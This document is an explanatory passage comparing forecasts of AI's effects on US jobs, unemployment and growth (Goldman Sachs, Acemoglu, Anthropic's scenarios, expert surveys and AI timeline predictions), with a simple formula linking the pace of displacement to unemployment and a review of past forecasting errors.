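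| Economists, if AI progresses rapidly | to 2030 | participation down from 62.6% to 59.1% | AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks |

Goldman Sachs counts everyone who has to leave a job, including people who start another one the following week. Acemoglu subtracts the jobs that AI creates, so his figure can be smaller even if the outcome is worse. His upper limit is a net loss of 4 percent, which would remove about 6.4 million jobs from today's payrolls. If everyone affected kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4 percent to nearly 8. Acemoglu expects the loss to be smaller than this limit.

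Forecasts of economic growth differ even more. Wan and colleagues contrast two of them. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add a total of 0.9 to 1.6 percent to output over a decade, while Amodei suggests it could enable growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, the economy would be 2.6 times as large after ten years.

### What Anthropic's scenarios assume

Korinek and colleagues calculate the share of the economy's tasks that AI does by multiplying the share it can affect by the share of those that people use it for. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks by 2030 and people use it for 60 percent of those, so it does 30 percent of all tasks. In the modest scenario, both shares are 20 percent, so AI does 4 percent of all tasks.

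The scenarios also differ in how much AI replaces workers and how easily those workers can find other work. In the modest scenario, AI does half of its tasks without a person, and one new task for people appears for every two that AI automates. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its tasks alone, no new tasks appear, and displaced knowledge workers, such as managers, programmers and clerks, find it much harder to move into other occupations. The extreme scenario therefore combines very capable AI and rapid adoption with unusually poor job prospects for displaced workers.

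By 2030 in that scenario, there are 21.5 percent fewer knowledge-work jobs than in mid-2026, a loss of about 13 jobs for every 100 people in the labour force. Other occupations add about 5 jobs per 100 people, and unemployment rises by the remaining 8. In the substantial scenario, about 2.5 of every 100 workers lose their knowledge-work jobs, but 1.8 of those 2.5 have moved to other occupations by 2030.

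Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios. Nearly all the difference appears after 2027, so the low unemployment of late 2026 is compatible with all of them. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case already understated what the data show.

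Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI as well as fast adoption. But the model takes AI's capability in 2030 as an assumption and calculates the consequences, so it does not predict whether self-improvement will happen. It does include AI speeding up research in general, but this raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. The modelers think this figure is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

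The Dutch economist Servaas Storm rejects the extreme scenario. He asks in Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* who would buy all the extra output if more than one in nine Americans had no job. The objection is serious because the model leaves out the fall in spending that mass unemployment would cause. But it mainly weakens the forecast of 15 percent growth, since a collapse in demand would push unemployment even higher than the model predicts.

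Storm also calculates that productivity would have to rise by 42 percent in five years, which he calls impossible because it has never happened. He gives the annual rate as more than 9 percent, but 42 percent over five years is about 7 percent a year. Either rate would be extraordinary for a rich country. The lack of precedent is a good reason to give the scenario a low probability, but it doesn't rule out a new kind of technology producing such growth.

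### How far forecasters disagree about the same AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the paper behind the Institute's summary, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked people how likely each scenario was and what would follow from it.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do. Respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay the use of AI.

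The economists gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and the moderate one 47 percent. Under rapid progress, they expected annual growth to reach 3.5 percent in 2050, up from 2.4 percent in 2025. They expected labour force participation to fall to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of that fall, or 10 million lost jobs. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in a blog post on the survey, reports that they forecast unemployment of 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050.

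The forecast of 6 percent unemployment, in a scenario where machines outperform every clerk, understates the loss of work because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. Combined with the forecast for participation, it implies that the share of adults in work would fall from about 60 percent in 2025 to 55.6 percent in 2030. About 12 million fewer people would be in work than if the share had held steady. The proportional loss would be as large as in the 2007–2009 recession, but it would take more than twice as long, and ageing would cause some of it.

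Many economists expected adoption to lag and mentioned shortages of chips and power, an ageing population and political instability. Even so, they were very unsure about the rapid scenario, with an 80 percent interval of 45.5 to 61 percent for labour force participation in 2050.

Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement mattered by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely forecasts spread:

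**total variance = variance between scenarios + average variance within scenarios**

The assumed speed of AI progress explains little of the variation in economists' forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes its share of the variance as 5.2 percent, which leaves nearly 95 percent among forecasts that assume the same speed. The trade site HCAMag gives the median forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 as 59.2 percent with slow progress, 57 percent with moderate progress and 55 percent with rapid progress. These medians differ by only about 4 points, while the interval for rapid progress alone spans more than 15.

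This counts against the 2025 argument by Tom Cunningham, who worked on the self-improvement paper, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But the 5.2 percent figure is low partly because most of these economists expect even extremely capable AI to change the economy fairly slowly. If they are wrong about that, the pace of AI progress matters far more than their answers suggest.

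Korinek and colleagues also show how much the results can vary when AI's capability and use stay the same. They ran the extreme scenario four times, changing only how quickly knowledge workers' pay falls when employers need fewer of them.

| Time for pay to adjust halfway | Knowledge workers' pay in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment among knowledge workers | Unemployment among all workers |
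|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.2% lower | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 year | 11.5% lower | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 2.4 years | 2.9% lower | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| about 7 years | 2.8% higher | 24.0% | 15.2% |

If pay adjusts at once, unemployment ends up lower than today, but knowledge workers earn little more than half what they would have earned without AI. A forecaster who predicts low unemployment may therefore still expect great hardship. Korinek and colleagues use an adjustment time of one year in their main scenario, and they note that economists have not agreed on a value.

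### When AI might become capable enough

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level depend heavily on how forecasters define that level. *AI 2027* expected an AI as good as the best programmer at the company that developed it by March 2027, but the AI Futures Project has since revised the paper's dates. Its April 2026 update estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. A forecast of when AI will match expert programmers is a poor guide to when bookkeepers will lose work.

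Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when "weakly general" AI will arrive. Such a system must, among other things, pass as human in a text conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. In July 2026 the users expected it in August 2028. They expected a stronger system, which would also have to assemble a model car, in October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a definition closer to office work: AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate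 predictions.

A labour shock could come long before then, because an AI as good as an average clerk, analyst and call-centre agent could put many people out of work while still failing the panel's test in dozens of other occupations. A median of 2050 is also consistent with the economists' 14 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, since forecasters who give that median can still see a real chance of a much earlier date.

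The wording of the question can matter as much as the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time needed for deployment, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The respondents therefore gave dates 69 years apart for two very similar achievements, which is a good reason not to rely on either date.

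All these forecasts predate METR's November report, whose mixed results could move them in either direction.

### How pace affects unemployment

The same number of displaced workers can cause a small or a large rise in unemployment, depending on how quickly they lose their jobs and find new ones. A simple approximation is

**added unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × years out of work**

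The same logic applies to a waiting room. If ten people arrive every hour and each waits half an hour, about five are waiting at any moment. For Goldman Sachs's figure of 9 percent of workers, the formula gives these percentage-point rises in the unemployment rate.

| Period over which 9% are displaced | Six months out of work | One year out of work |
|---|---|---|
| ten years | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| five years | 0.9 | 1.8 |
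| two years | 2.25 | 4.5 |

At the pace Goldman Sachs expects, AI would displace 1.5 million people a year, about as many as American employers now lay off in a month. Even if each of them took a year to find work, unemployment would rise only from 4 percent to 4.9 percent. If the same total displacement happened over two years, and each person again took a year to find work, unemployment would reach 8.5 percent.

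Six months is somewhat longer than normal. About 22 percent of unemployed Americans found a job each month from 2010 to 2019, according to Korinek and colleagues, which corresponds to four and a half months out of work. In a survey for the same paper, the median American adult expected someone displaced by AI in 2030 to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

For unemployment to reach the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei warns of, it would have to rise by 6 to 16 percentage points from its present level. If displaced workers were out of work for a year, 6 to 16 percent of workers would have to be displaced every year. If they were out of work for six months, the share would be 12 to 32 percent. These rates are roughly 7 to 35 times the average pace that Goldman Sachs expects.

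So far, displacement seems to be slower than Goldman Sachs's average of 1.5 million jobs a year. IBTimes UK reports that employers blamed AI for 120,136 of the job cuts they announced from January to September 2026. At that rate, the yearly total would be about 160,000, roughly a ninth of Goldman Sachs's average. Goldman Sachs also estimates that 25,000 jobs a month are lost because AI replaces human tasks, while 9,000 are gained because it helps workers. Before subtracting those gains, the losses are about a fifth of the average pace.

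A recession could raise both terms of the formula at once. Goldman Sachs warned in October that companies facing weak demand might automate faster to cut labour costs, as they have in earlier downturns. If a third of the ten-year displacement, or 3 percent of workers, came in a single recession year and none of those workers found a job for a year, AI would add 3 percentage points to unemployment instead of 0.45, on top of the increase caused by the recession itself. A forecast of displacement over a decade can therefore still include a labour shock.

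The formula leaves out several effects. Displaced workers spend less, so shops and restaurants may lay off staff whom AI could not have replaced. If one other person loses a job for every three workers displaced, the rise in unemployment is a third larger. People also tend to stay out of work longer when many are looking at once, because growing employers can recruit and train only a limited number at a time.

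The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, so it would understate job losses if some displaced workers gave up searching. If a third of them did, the rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.25.

Finally, people may move into another job that AI soon takes over. Goldman Sachs's 9 percent counts workers, so the formula underestimates the rise if many of them are displaced more than once.

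### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13 percent by mid-2022, but it solved 50 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

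The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is probably still underestimating progress by a wide margin. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the date when machines would outperform people at every task 13 years earlier than those surveyed in 2022 did.

Older predictions often erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Benchmark forecasts are also easier to test than forecasts of general ability, because people can check whether a model solved the Olympiad problems but can argue for years about whether it has matched a lawyer.

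Forecasts of job losses have more often been too early than too late. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. American payrolls have since grown from roughly 136 million jobs to 159 million. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could technically do, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

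These failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who infers a number of lost jobs directly from a benchmark score. They are weaker evidence about the AI that Amodei expects, which would do whole jobs rather than single tasks such as reading scans.

Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not failed yet. Unemployment has fallen slightly since he made it, which makes the early part of his range look wrong. According to Fortune (2026), his colleague McCrory accepts that standard economic models allow for an extreme outcome if AI automates innovation itself, but doesn't expect it as soon or on such a scale as Amodei does.

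Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known, so nobody can say with confidence which forecasters to trust. The survey by Karger and colleagues should help, because it recorded numerical forecasts for 2030 from economists, AI experts and superforecasters. If a labour shock is coming within a few years, it would have begun by then.
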